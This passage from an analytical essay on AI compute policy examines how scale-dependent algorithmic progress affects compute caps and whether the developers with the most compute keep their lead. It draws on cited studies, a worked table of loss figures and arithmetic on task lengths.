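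Lifting a cap on compute could also have a larger effect than imposing it. If researchers kept developing designs for large models during the cap, then under min(A, T) × T the full delayed benefit of those designs would arrive as compute grew. In the worked example, raising T from 100 to 10,000 multiplies ability by 10,000, compared with 100 under the simpler formula. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers under a cap would have little reason to develop such designs and no large runs in which to test them.

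Some proposals would let training compute grow while slowing the improvement of algorithms. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, which envisages training runs growing from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Scale dependence makes the slowdown harder to achieve, because a better design's advantage becomes more obvious as compute increases. If nobody had invented the transformer until now, a badly built one might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice it at once.

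### Whether the largest developers keep their lead

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better designs have helped large developers much more than small ones, which suggests that design progress widens the lead of developers with the most compute.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lead may nevertheless disappear, depending on how we measure it. Four of its five authors also worked on the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The paper compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so even the fixed budget buys more effective compute each year. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap closes.

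Two measures of the same models can give conflicting results. Suppose that the scaling exponent is 0.1 and that, each year, shared progress quadruples the effective compute a dollar buys and the larger developer also quadruples its spending.

| Year | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
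| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 16 |

The difference rises, peaks after about five years and then shrinks towards zero, while the ratio grows for ever. (The later rows are only arithmetic. No company could quadruple its spending for 20 years.)

The same thing happens with practical tasks. If the smaller developer's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the larger developer's on 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task, they complete a ten-step task 90% and 99% of the time. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, they succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference most users would hardly notice. But the length of task each completes half the time grows from 69 to 693 steps for the smaller developer's model and from 693 to 6,931 for the larger developer's. A customer who wants to delegate ever longer projects would still pay for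 the larger developer's model.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that a measure with an upper limit always favours convergence. When a measure has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective training compute. Log(log C) grows extremely slowly, so a lead persists on most useful unlimited measures.

The proof also covers design progress that depends on scale. A design that improves the scaling exponent has the same effect as making the larger developer's compute grow faster. Because the proof allows any difference in growth rates, the gap on a bounded measure still closes eventually. The two studies are therefore compatible. The larger developer can gain far more in compute efficiency and still lose its lead on a test that both models nearly master.

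But scale dependence can greatly change how long this takes. If better algorithms stopped helping the developer with the fixed budget, as they would in the extreme case of min(A, T) × T, only hardware would raise that developer's effective compute. Barnett estimates that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase would take 26 years, compared with five at the fourfold rate in the example. Secrecy has a similar effect, since a developer that keeps its best designs to itself slows everyone else's progress. The gap still closes in the long run, but the lead would last throughout a company's or government's ten-year plan.

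The danger from a model may depend on whether it passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a hazardous laboratory procedure. Smaller developers' models would eventually pass it too, so restricting those developers' access to chips would delay but not stop them. In cyberattacks, the outcome may depend instead on whether the attacker's model is better than the defender's. The developer with more compute could then keep an advantage even after both developers' models have passed every fixed test.
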